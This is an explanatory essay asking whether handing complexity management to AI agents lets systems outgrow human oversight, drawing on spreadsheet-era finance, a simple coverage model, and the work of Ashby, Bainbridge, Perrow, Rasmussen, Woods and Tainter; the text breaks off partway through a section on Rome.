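# Does delegating complexity management to AI raise system complexity beyond what humans can oversee?

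## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

Power grids, banks and large software products have more working parts than any one person can follow. For decades, people have relied on machines to do part of the work of keeping such systems running as their owners intend. The latest of these machines are AI agents, AI systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. Machines often do this work better than people. The worry is that if complexity becomes easy to handle, organisations may build larger, faster and more interdependent systems, until the people responsible for them can no longer supervise them.

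The electronic spreadsheet is a small, familiar case. Until the late 1970s, accountants worked on paper ledgers, where changing one figure meant redoing every total that depended on it. Levy (1984), in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, described a Cincinnati accountant, Don Jackson, whose twenty-hour jobs took 15 minutes with the software. Some users surely kept the time they saved, but executives who had made do with quarterly figures could now have weekly or even daily ones, and takeover specialists used the software to look for targets. On Wall Street, people used it to try out one deal structure after another, according to Goldstein's *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (2015). The United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 but 600,000 more accountants, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, and many jobs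 in high finance barely existed before.

Some of the finance that followed was very hard to check. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a security that pays out from a pool of loans or other debts, and a CDO-squared pays out from a pool of CDOs. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave while at the Bank of England, Haldane (2009) estimated that an investor would have to read about 200 pages to understand a security built on home mortgages and more than a billion pages to understand a CDO-squared.

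In *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse*, Croll (2009) showed that banks and rating agencies valued CDOs in large, complicated spreadsheets, and suggested a link between those spreadsheets and the crash. The link is much less well documented than the use of spreadsheets. Haldane attributed the growth in complexity to banks' pursuit of diversification and higher returns, and easier calculation may only have made the products practical.

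### Complexity, coupling, opacity and oversight

Complexity here means how many parts a system has and how many ways they affect one another. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) uses Herbert Simon's 1962 definition, in which a complex system has many parts that interact in ways that are not simple, so that even someone who knows the parts and their rules cannot easily infer what the whole will do.

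Interactions between parts cause most of the difficulty because their number can grow much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 10 parts to 100 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950, a 110-fold increase.

Those are only possible pairs, and a good designer avoids most of them. Suppose a designer sorts the hundred parts into ten modules of ten, and each module affects the others only through one agreed interface. Each module has 45 pairs inside it, which makes 450, and the ten modules form another 45 pairs among themselves. The total is 495, a tenth of the original number. Haldane recommended something similar for finance. If a hundred banks trade through a central counterparty, a clearing house that stands between buyer and seller, they need a hundred links where they might have had 4,950. But every bank then depends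 on the clearing house, and Haldane warned that networks built around a few hubs are fragile when a hub gets into trouble. Still, a system can grow a good deal in size without its complexity growing nearly as much.

Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when a change in one reaches the other quickly, with little slack or time for anyone to intervene. A clerk who retypes figures from one report into another has a chance to notice an odd one. If the two files are linked, the odd figure carries over immediately. Complexity and tight coupling together create the conditions for what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, which no design can fully prevent.

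A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot work out why it behaves as it does. Complexity tends to make a system opaque, but so do other things. Croll observed that a spreadsheet feels transparent at first but becomes opaque as it grows, when it is badly structured, or when somebody else built it. Mitch Kapor, whose company made the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, told Levy that when you look at the final results, you have "no way of knowing what ...".

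Oversight covers three separate abilities: understanding a system, checking its results, and stopping or correcting it. A passenger can pull a train's emergency brake without knowing how the engine works. People can also spot an error and still fail to correct it.

Something like that went wrong at Credit Suisse in 2007. The bank held CDOs and similar securities that a few traders had priced too high, partly on purpose. Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, fined the bank's UK operations £5.6 million. Its *Final Notice* (2008) found that the CDO business relied too heavily on large spreadsheets with multiple entries, and that the resulting lack of transparency hindered supervision. Understanding was poor, but the checks partly worked. Staff identified significant price discrepancies in August and September 2007 and questioned the traders, but did not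 challenge their answers hard enough. The mispricing lasted about five months, into February 2008, and the group wrote down $2.65 billion. The regulator also blamed deference to star traders, the checkers' lack of seniority and muddled reporting lines, so simpler spreadsheets would have helped but probably would not have been enough.

### The four steps

The claim breaks down into four steps, and it needs all of them:

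1. Automation makes complexity cheaper to manage.
2. Organisations spend the saving on more complexity or tighter coupling.
3. Human checking capacity does not keep pace.
4. Errors pass that people can neither catch nor reverse.

Hardly anyone disputes that automation can make complexity easier to manage, and Jackson's 15 minutes are a fair example. The argument depends more on rebound, the growth in complexity or load that follows when complexity becomes easier to manage. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, called this the "law of stretched systems": every system operates at its capacity, and people use any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo of activity. In one of his examples, from a review of the Gulf War, designers meant much of the equipment to lighten operators' work, but commanders used it to demand that operators do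 more, faster and in more complex ways.

There is a plausible mechanism behind this. Bob Frankston, who co-wrote the first electronic spreadsheet, told Levy that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to run the numbers. A convenience had become something everyone expected. Rebound is therefore easy to believe as a common pattern, but it seems too strong as a law. "Every system" allows no exceptions, and Woods offers no count of the cases in which people kept the saving.

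Haldar, in *The Complexity Ratchet*, a blog post, argues that the growth is also irreversible, because people come to depend on the new structures. Haldar finds this rather hopeful. Complicated finance needed more accountants, so AI might keep people in work by the same route. Haldar also gives the obvious rebuttal, which is that AI may manage the new complexity by itself, and human experts may go the way of farmers, whose numbers collapsed while food output grew. The post is about jobs, but the choice between accountants and farmers matters for oversight too. In an accountants' future plenty of people still know the work well enough to check it. In a farmers' future few do. (Even the accountants are a mixed blessing here, since they build models as well as check them.)

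Firms can have a reason to let errors through. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling with growth in computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost of verifying the result rises where feedback is slow and qualified experts are scarce. In the model, firms respond by deploying unverified work, and hidden risks build up. This is theory, and it leaves out the possibility that firms lose customers or face lawsuits over bad work. It does explain why a shortage of people to check the work need not slow deployment.

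The last step also requires that people cannot reverse the error, a much stronger condition than missing it for a while. Credit Suisse eventually found its mispricing and corrected the books. A Texas oil and gas company in Levy's account is a closer example. It lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of errors in a spreadsheet model, and then fired several executives. The company found the errors only after it had lost the money.

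### A simple model of coverage

Simple arithmetic shows when these steps lead to a loss of oversight. Coverage is the share of a system's changes or decisions that people can check well enough to catch errors. It equals checking capacity divided by checking load, up to a maximum of 100%. If delegation multiplies capacity by *a* and load by *b*, the ratio of capacity to load is multiplied by *a/b*. The example below uses a hypothetical organisation that starts with 100 hours of checking capacity and a load of 100 hours.

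| What happens | *a* | *b* | Hours available | Hours needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers get better tools, the system stays the same | 2 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 100%, with 100 hours spare |
| The system grows as fast as checking capacity | 2 | 2 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| The system grows faster than checking capacity | 2 | 4 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| Supervisors lose skill while the system doubles | 0.8 | 2 | 80 | 200 | 40% |

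If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, people check twice as much as before but still miss half. A manager who tracks only the amount of checking would see an improvement.

The table's bottom row allows *a* to fall below 1. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) describes one way this could happen. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if machines take over the work that juniors practise on, there will be fewer capable evaluators, but only once those juniors would have become senior. Gan calls the prediction untested.

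Gan's own formula for coverage adds a useful term, the share of checking that machines can do mechanically at any volume. Call it *m*:

coverage = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (human capacity ÷ human load), up to a maximum of 1.

If *m* is 0.2 and people can handle half of their load, coverage is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles, people can handle only a quarter of their load, and coverage drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. If *m* is 1, doubling the output does not change coverage. So two fields with the same amount of new work and the same number of experts can have very different coverage, depending on how much of the checking a machine can do reliably.

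Real values of *a* and *b* are hard to find, partly because it is unclear what to count as load, as bank supervision shows. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, found that the number of UK financial supervisors had risen almost forty-fold since the late 1970s. The data that a bank had to report rose fifty-fold, from about 150 entries in 1974 to more than 7,500. Dividing the growth in supervisors by the growth in data gives about 0.8, which suggests that supervision fell slightly behind. But the number of calculations behind a large bank's capital requirement rose from fewer than ten, which someone could do by hand, to several million. By that measure, *b* is in the hundreds of thousands and supervision looks hopeless. Neither estimate is very reliable, because supervisors also got computers, so headcount understates *a*, and nobody needs to check several million calculations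 one at a time.

Gan describes a case in which capacity did keep up. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, reviewed 1,565 submissions in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026, about twelve times as many. The number of reviews rose sixteen-fold, from 4,764 to 75,859. Part of that increase came from a rule the organisers introduced in 2025 that every submission must have an author who also reviews, so each addition to the load brings some capacity with it. The effect on quality is less clear, but any decline is mild. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though it was even shorter in 2019. Reviewers' confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, with most of the drop occurring by 2023.

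Coverage also gives every decision equal weight, even though some matter more than others. A supervisor who can check only half the work may still catch most of the serious errors by choosing the riskier half.

### What would count against the claim

The strongest evidence against the claim would be that complexity stays stable after automation, or that checking capacity grows at least as fast as load. Complexity could stay stable if organisations kept the savings instead of using them to expand the system, or if they stopped adding parts because each one brought less benefit than the last. If checking capacity kept up with load, complexity could rise without reducing coverage. A study therefore cannot establish the claim by measuring only how much a system grows, or only how tired or careless its supervisors become. Systems also grow for reasons unrelated to automation, so the best evidence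 would compare similar systems with and without it.

Oversight capacity can catch up with complexity without more inspectors, for example when people find something simpler to check. Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. The risk-weighted capital ratio, which weights each asset by its estimated risk and takes several million calculations for the biggest banks, did not distinguish these 37 from the survivors beforehand. The leverage ratio, which treats all assets alike, did. In a sample of some 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio did better, so the simpler measure is not always the better one, but it would have given supervisors of the biggest and most complicated banks a better warning.

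Machines can do some of the checking too. Kolt and colleagues expect that manual oversight may be ineffective at the scale of AI systems and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its flaws. Whether this counts against the claim depends on whether people can check the automated results. A tool that points a reviewer to an error the reviewer can confirm raises *a*. If the reviewer cannot test the tool's results, the tool is another system that people need to oversee.

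## Theories of control, automation and accidents, 1956 to the 2000s

A machine that controls a complicated system usually has to be fairly complicated itself. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a precise version of this in the 1950s. His result helps explain why people find it hard to supervise machines that manage complexity well, though it leaves more ways around this difficulty than a quick summary suggests.

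### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, starts with a game between two players. D, the source of disturbances, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D plays 1 | b | **a** | c |
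| D plays 2 | **a** | c | b |
| D plays 3 | c | b | **a** |

R can always win this game by playing β against 1, α against 2 and γ against 3. Without the γ column, R can still get an *a* against 1 and 2, but can get only *b* or *c* against 3. With a single column, R has no influence on the outcome, and all three outcomes will turn up sooner or later.

The general result assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if R makes the same move against two different disturbances, the results will differ. Suppose D has *r* rows and R has *c* columns. Each column can produce a given outcome only once, so R can get the same outcome in at most *c* rows. Across all *r* rows, there must therefore be at least *r/c* different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, there are at least three outcomes. To hold the system to a single outcome, R needs at least as many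 responses as there are disturbances.

Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety", and this result is the law of requisite variety. He usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

With eight disturbances (3 bits) and two responses (1 bit), at least 2 bits of variety get through, or four different outcomes.

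Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment". It is a theorem about tables, so no new device can break it, but a real system may not resemble the table. Some disturbances do no harm even if nobody responds to them, such as a bite that doesn't get through a tortoise's shell. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts an extra term for this kind of buffering. Disturbances can also be less varied than they look. Twenty alarms amount to one problem if they always go off together. Ashby called such a pattern a constraint, and thought that finding one might be the only hope for a regulator that could not increase its capacity. He also argued that large systems are hard to regulate mostly because more parts tend to bring more kinds of disturbance, not because of size itself.

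Ashby also considered the person who delegates regulation to a machine, and found that delegation can give people more control over a system than they had before. A thermostatically controlled water bath, for example, might face only three disturbances: a cold draught, sunshine, or somebody putting a cold flask in it. A run of 400 disturbances can happen in 3⁴⁰⁰ different orders, yet a machine with three fixed responses can deal with every one of them. If a regulator works perfectly, whoever sets its target has complete control over the outcome without having to think about the disturbances.

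A better controller can be harder to supervise in detail if it may be wrong. The theorem does not prove this, but it seems a reasonable inference. If the task really requires a thousand different responses, a person who wants to correct any wrong choice needs to tell about a thousand situations apart. The controller need not be harder to stop, though. A supervisor who can only let it run or shut it down has enough variety if shutting down is always safe, which is true of many factory machines but not of an aircraft in the air.

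Ashby also noticed that a good regulator hides the disturbances it deals with. Passengers with a good pilot have a smooth flight and cannot tell whether it is gusty outside. A regulator that acts only on errors in the outcome, like the thermostat, has the same limitation. The better it keeps the temperature constant, the less information it gets about what is disturbing the bath. People who supervise a system by watching only the outcome also learn less about the disturbances the better the system is regulated.

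### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

By the early 1980s, computers ran much of the normal operation of many industrial plants, and human operators stood by to take over when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement could add to the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove.

Her argument begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and so try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also can't automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job.

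Those tasks include taking over in an emergency, and the operator gets little practice for it. Studies of process operators had found that experienced ones could move a plant to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and oscillated around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades as well, and people acquire the useful kind mainly by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. (Gan's prediction about junior staff and future evaluators has the same delay in it.)

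When the computer can no longer control the plant and an operator has to take over, something unusual is probably wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have time to do that.

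The rest of the operator's job is monitoring. Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

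Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions, a job Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The computer decides faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking its work.

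Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, much as Ashby's good pilot hides the wind. If a valve leaks slowly, for instance, the controller may compensate until it no longer can, so that the operator sees a trend only when it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on training, because operators get little practice on the job.

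Only parts of this argument had been tested. The vigilance result came from experiments, as did some of the findings she cited on operators' skill. She combined these with knowledge of plants to argue that automation leads to lost practice and then to botched takeovers. She did not show that automated plants had more accidents than manual ones, and her own sources were mixed. In one study, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Direct experiments on people who supervise automation became common only later.

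Bainbridge also thought that much of the damage was avoidable. If shutting down is cheap and safe, the system can do so automatically. Operators can run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to work by methods and at a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. This last remedy limits the computer's advantage to what people can check, and an organisation under pressure may not accept the lost efficiency.

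Procedures do not solve the problem either, because they cannot cover every situation and operators have to fill in the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and design in general, which often try to eliminate variability in human performance. According to the paper, few of these measures would work if people did not vary what they do. Ashby's theorem gives some support to this claim, since a team that always responds in the same way has very little variety with which to counter an unexpected disturbance.

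### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow studied failures that even a well-trained operator could not handle. His main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance, so the water did not get through. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only the command sent to the valve.

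Emergency pumps then began to inject water into the reactor. The operators cut them back because their instruments suggested that the cooling circuit was getting too full, which their training had taught them to avoid. In fact the reactor was losing water, and steam was forming inside it. About two hours into the accident, somebody who had just arrived worked out that the relief valve was leaking, and the crew closed another valve behind it. More than half the core melted, though the plant released little radioactivity.

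In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device, an indicator light. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but not all four together, because nobody had foreseen how the failures would interact. Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident. "Normal" means that such accidents are inherent in the system, though they can be very rare.

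His theory places systems on a grid with two dimensions. The first is how their parts interact, from linear to complex. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a failure affects the parts that people expect it to affect. In a complex system, faults can interact in surprising ways. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a problem can turn up far from its source. The second dimension is coupling, which depends on how much delay, slack and substitution the system allows.

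| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies |

System accidents belong mainly to the top right of the grid, where people cannot work out what is happening and have little time to try. A dam falls outside that corner because engineers can understand why it failed, even if the failure is disastrous. So does a university, where interactions are often unexpected but there is usually time to find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

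Those systems also need contradictory forms of management. They need central control because tight coupling requires fast responses and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But they also need local control because their interactions are complex, and the operators closest to a strange combination of small failures have the best chance of understanding it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, and thought societies should abandon or sharply scale back some potentially catastrophic systems.

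In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow also argues that typical safety precautions add to complexity and may help create new kinds of accident. One example is the light at Three Mile Island that was meant to alert operators to a stuck valve but helped to mislead them. But a safety device can add an interaction and still be worth having. Suppose one device fails in one emergency out of 100. Adding a second, independent device would reduce the rate at which both fail to one in 10,000. If the second device also introduces a new way for both to fail, which occurs once in 1,000 emergencies, the combined rate is about 11 in 10,000. That is 11 times the rate the designers expected, but still only about a ninth of the rate with one device. The new device would make things worse overall only if it caused both to fail in more than about one emergency out of 100. Perrow's "may" is therefore important,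 because whether a precaution does more harm than good depends on the particular system.

The theory also has a narrow scope, since Perrow considers system accidents vastly rarer than ordinary component failures. His entry says that the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not truly system accidents, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes. Even Three Mile Island is an awkward example. Nobody does anything seriously wrong in a pure system accident, but Perrow writes that people throughout the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Three of the four failures had happened before, so a company that learned better from experience might have avoided the disaster.

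Technology can also move systems away from the dangerous combination of complexity and tight coupling. According to Perrow, almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become more linear or more loosely coupled. The jet engine is simpler in this sense than the piston engine, and air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes. But Perrow also describes how American power companies scaled up a navy reactor design to an unsafe level to save money. Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient. People may therefore accept tighter coupling in exchange for efficiency.

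### High reliability and the nuclear weapons record

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow considered nearly impossible: run complex and hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Their cases included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. The resulting high-reliability theory emphasises constant training, learning from experience, and a commitment to safety at every level.

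The carriers dealt with the dilemma about central control by keeping a strict hierarchy for routine work but shifting authority to the people with the relevant knowledge when operations became intense. Even a junior sailor who saw something dangerous could stop flight operations. The psychologist Karl Weick suggested that a strong shared culture made this possible, because people who had learned to start from the same assumptions could decide locally and still act consistently.

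These studies are evidence that complex, tightly coupled work can be safe for long periods, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not easily tell whether less reliable organisations had the same habits. Navies also spend a great deal on training and spare personnel, and a company that automates to cut costs may not. Copying some of the habits may not be enough. Healthcare has tried checklists and a blame-free culture, but *Safety III* (2026) finds relatively limited progress against preventable harm beyond a few targeted areas.

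In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared how well the two theories explained accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a demanding case for Perrow, since few organisations have a stronger reason to avoid accidents. According to Perrow's entry, high-reliability theory explained the events less well. Group interests and production pressures repeatedly took priority over safety, training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents or drew counterproductive lessons. Sagan later argued that redundant safety systems could do more harm than good.

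Sagan's study does compare the theories, but it did not settle the dispute. The near misses show that the system was less reliable than its safety record implied, yet none of them led to an accidental nuclear war. A defender of high-reliability theory can therefore say that the defences worked, while Perrow can reply that the outcome was lucky, and such events are too rare to rule out either interpretation.

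Interactive complexity and coupling are also hard to measure. They have no standard unit, and Perrow placed systems on his grid by his own judgement. If a system is called complex only after its parts have interacted in a surprising way, the theory can explain any accident afterwards but cannot predict one. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker developed measures of complexity and coupling for petroleum plants and used them to test Perrow's categories. Perrow reports that the results supported his theory and even extended it. The categories are therefore testable in at least one industry, where the plants are fairly similar, but these measures do not provide a scale for comparing a refinery with a bank.

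Perrow took some comfort from the year 2000, when many people had feared that computers would mishandle the new date. Many failures occurred, but they remained isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suited single, hard-wired systems better than the loose networks that connect them. Extensive repairs beforehand had also helped, so this was not a clean test either.

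### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Perrow's grid shows where accidents are likely, but it explains little about how a safe organisation becomes dangerous over time. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had spent decades working on the safety of industrial plants, offered an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997).

He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. People constantly vary how they work, so the point jitters like a molecule in a gas. But managers push away from bankruptcy and towards efficiency, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the point towards the safety boundary.

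Backup defences can make the drift harder to see. If a plant has several layers of protection, somebody can skip one and nothing happens. The shortcut saves time and soon becomes normal. People in other departments take their own shortcuts, nobody knows how many layers are left, and eventually an ordinary slip causes an accident.

Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions made in different places and at different times. Extra equipment, excess loads and routinely high passenger numbers affected the ship's stability. Managers had moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route, where the harbour required a different docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each person was trying to do their own job cheaply and quickly, and none of them could easily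 see how all these decisions combined.

The model also predicts that safety improvements will partly disappear. If engineers widen the margin between normal work and an accident, people may adapt by working closer to the new limit, a form of rebound that uses up the added safety. Rasmussen mentions radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. This adaptation can leave people worse off if the improved system gives them less room to recover once they lose control.

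Rasmussen's account of how accidents happen is persuasive, but he based it largely on cases that ended in accidents. He drew on court reports about Bhopal, Chernobyl, Zeebrugge and the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, and worked back to the pressures that led to them. Nearly every company is under pressure to cut costs, and most do not have a disaster. Perrow's entry makes this complaint about accident investigations in general: investigators blame the conditions they find at the scene, and nobody looks at the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. To test the model, researchers would need to follow many organisations over time and measure how close each one was to its safety boundary, which is hard because often only an accident reveals where the boundary is.

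*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the idea into a computer simulation. The simulated organisation drifted as Rasmussen had described, much as power grids gradually approach their limits in a later model of blackouts. Such a simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it cannot show how often real organisations behave that way.

Drift is not inevitable in the model. Safety campaigns push against it, though Rasmussen thought they worked only while people kept them up. He preferred to make the boundaries visible and let people practise working near them. This might also make an organisation more efficient, since workers who know where the boundaries are need a smaller margin. For automation, this suggests that a machine should show how much it is compensating to keep conditions normal, as well as whether they are normal, because a steady reading alone could come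 from either a healthy system or one close to its limit.

### The law of stretched systems

Rasmussen's gradients give a reason to expect what Woods called the law of stretched systems, in which organisations use each improvement to demand more. Woods traced the law to a 1997 remark by the organisational consultant Larry Hirschhorn, recorded in the workshop report *A Tale of Two Stories* by Cook, Woods and Miller. By 2006 it was one of several "laws" of work with machines in a book by Woods and the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, explains that Woods and Hollnagel inferred these laws from successes and failures in many industries. The law is therefore a generalisation from cases, and is much less firmly established than Ashby's theorem or the results of the vigilance experiments. Sanderson suggests that analysts use it as a guide to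 what they might find, and stay alert for cases where the pattern is absent.

Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, supply one of the clearest cases of the pattern. Hospitals used to have slack. If intensive care was full, a new patient could wait in the recovery room. Modern management techniques and information systems helped hospitals cut inefficiency, and much of the slack went with it. When every unit is full, the hospital "goes solid", a term from nuclear power for a boiler that has filled completely with water and become hard to control. (The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water because they feared something similar.)

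A surgical team at a large American hospital was finishing a routine operation but could not move the patient out because the recovery room was full. One patient there was waiting for a bed in intensive care. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him, so the operating theatre could not be cleared until the relative arrived. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each operation to an expected discharge, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds.

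This example combines rebound with tighter coupling, and the system needed more supervision as a result. Better information allowed the hospital to run with less slack, and managers then needed still more information to keep it running. Cook and Rasmussen warn that information technology is a powerful form of coupling, so any safety it adds may be lost if people use it to work closer to the limits of safe operation. They also admit that there was little research on the subject, and their evidence consists of examples and a model.

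Hospitals only partly fit the law that every system operates at its capacity. If they were always at capacity, "going solid" would be their normal condition and not a distinct, dangerous state. Cook and Rasmussen describe hospital units as usually loosely coupled, with enough slack to absorb a bad day. Managers can use up that slack, and they often have a financial reason to, but how much they use varies by hospital and by month.

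## Declining returns on social complexity, from Tainter in 1988 to AI

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the American archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, canals and rules, all of which have running costs. Later additions tend to bring less benefit for the money. A society that has spent its reserves on them may not survive a crisis that it would once have got through.

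### Tainter's curve

Tainter's "complexity" includes a society's size, its specialised occupations, its layers of authority and the information its people have to process, so it is broader than a count of parts and interactions. He compares the 3,000 to 6,000 cultural elements that early anthropologists listed for the native peoples of western North America with the more than 500,000 types of artefact that American forces landed at Casablanca in the Second World War. He defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of an established level of complexity, within a few decades at most, so an empire that slowly loses provinces has declined but not collapsed.

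The costs spread from one part of society to the next. Suppose a state builds irrigation canals and appoints officials to run them. Farmers must then grow more food to feed the officials and the soldiers who defend the canals. To keep everybody paying, the state also has to spend more on coercion or on persuading people that its rule is legitimate.

People usually start with easy solutions that need few resources, so later ones need more resources for what they achieve. Tainter's examples are mostly modern because modern records are better. Each of the first two years of schooling raised a Soviet worker's production skills by 14.5 percent on average, the third by 8 percent, and the fourth to sixth by only 4 to 5 percent each. In a sample of seventeen research laboratories, doubling the amount of research between 1950 and 1960 took a 450 percent increase in spending.

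Total returns can keep rising while marginal returns (the benefit of one more unit) fall, as with the Soviet workers, who were still learning in their sixth year. The invented numbers below show the difference. Each unit of complexity, such as a government department, costs 10 a year to run.

| Departments | Benefit of the last one | Total benefit | Total cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
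| 2 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 82 | 50 | 32 |
| 6 | −12 | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Marginal returns fall from the third department onwards, but the total keeps rising until the fifth. The sixth brings it back down to 70, which the society had already reached with three departments at half the cost. Tainter's own graph has the same shape: a steep climb, a flatter one, a peak and then a descent. (He labels it the "marginal product" of complexity, which is confusing, because the height of the curve is the total benefit and the marginal return is its slope.)

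The last column matters most in an emergency. If a drought or an invasion costs 35 in a single year, a society with three or four departments has 40 to spare and gets through. With five departments it has only 32 and falls short, even though its total benefit is at its highest. Tainter thinks that a large enough emergency always comes eventually. He also warns that people who pay higher taxes every year and get little in return may stop supporting the state or try to break away from it.

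An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* complains that Tainter never properly explains why a state can't develop to the best point on the curve of returns to complexity and stop there. Tainter's main answer is that new problems keep arriving. Hunter-gatherers can scatter when food runs short, but a dense farming population usually has nowhere to go and must solve each problem where it is. The reviewer found better answers scattered through the book. Lobbyists look for loopholes and regulators close them, which creates work for specialists on both sides. City crowds who receive free bread come to expect it. These examples help explain why complexity is hard to remove, much like the ratchet that Haldar described in modern finance. They apply to organisations more than to knowledge, because a country can close a laboratory and keep its discoveries.

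### What happened to Rome

The Western Roman Empire is Tainter's best-documented case. Conquest was highly profitable at first. In 167 BC the Romans seized the Macedonian king's treasury and could stop taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon, in what is now Turkey, raised the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria raised it to 340 million.

Rome could plunder a province only once, but it had to pay for governors and garrisons there for centuries. By the time of Augustus, who ended the policy of expansion, Rome was running out of neighbours worth conquering. Persia was too strong, and the lands beyond the northern frontier would not have repaid the cost of conquest. The state now had to rely on yearly taxes, mostly from farming, which usually covered ordinary spending but left it with trouble paying for a crisis.

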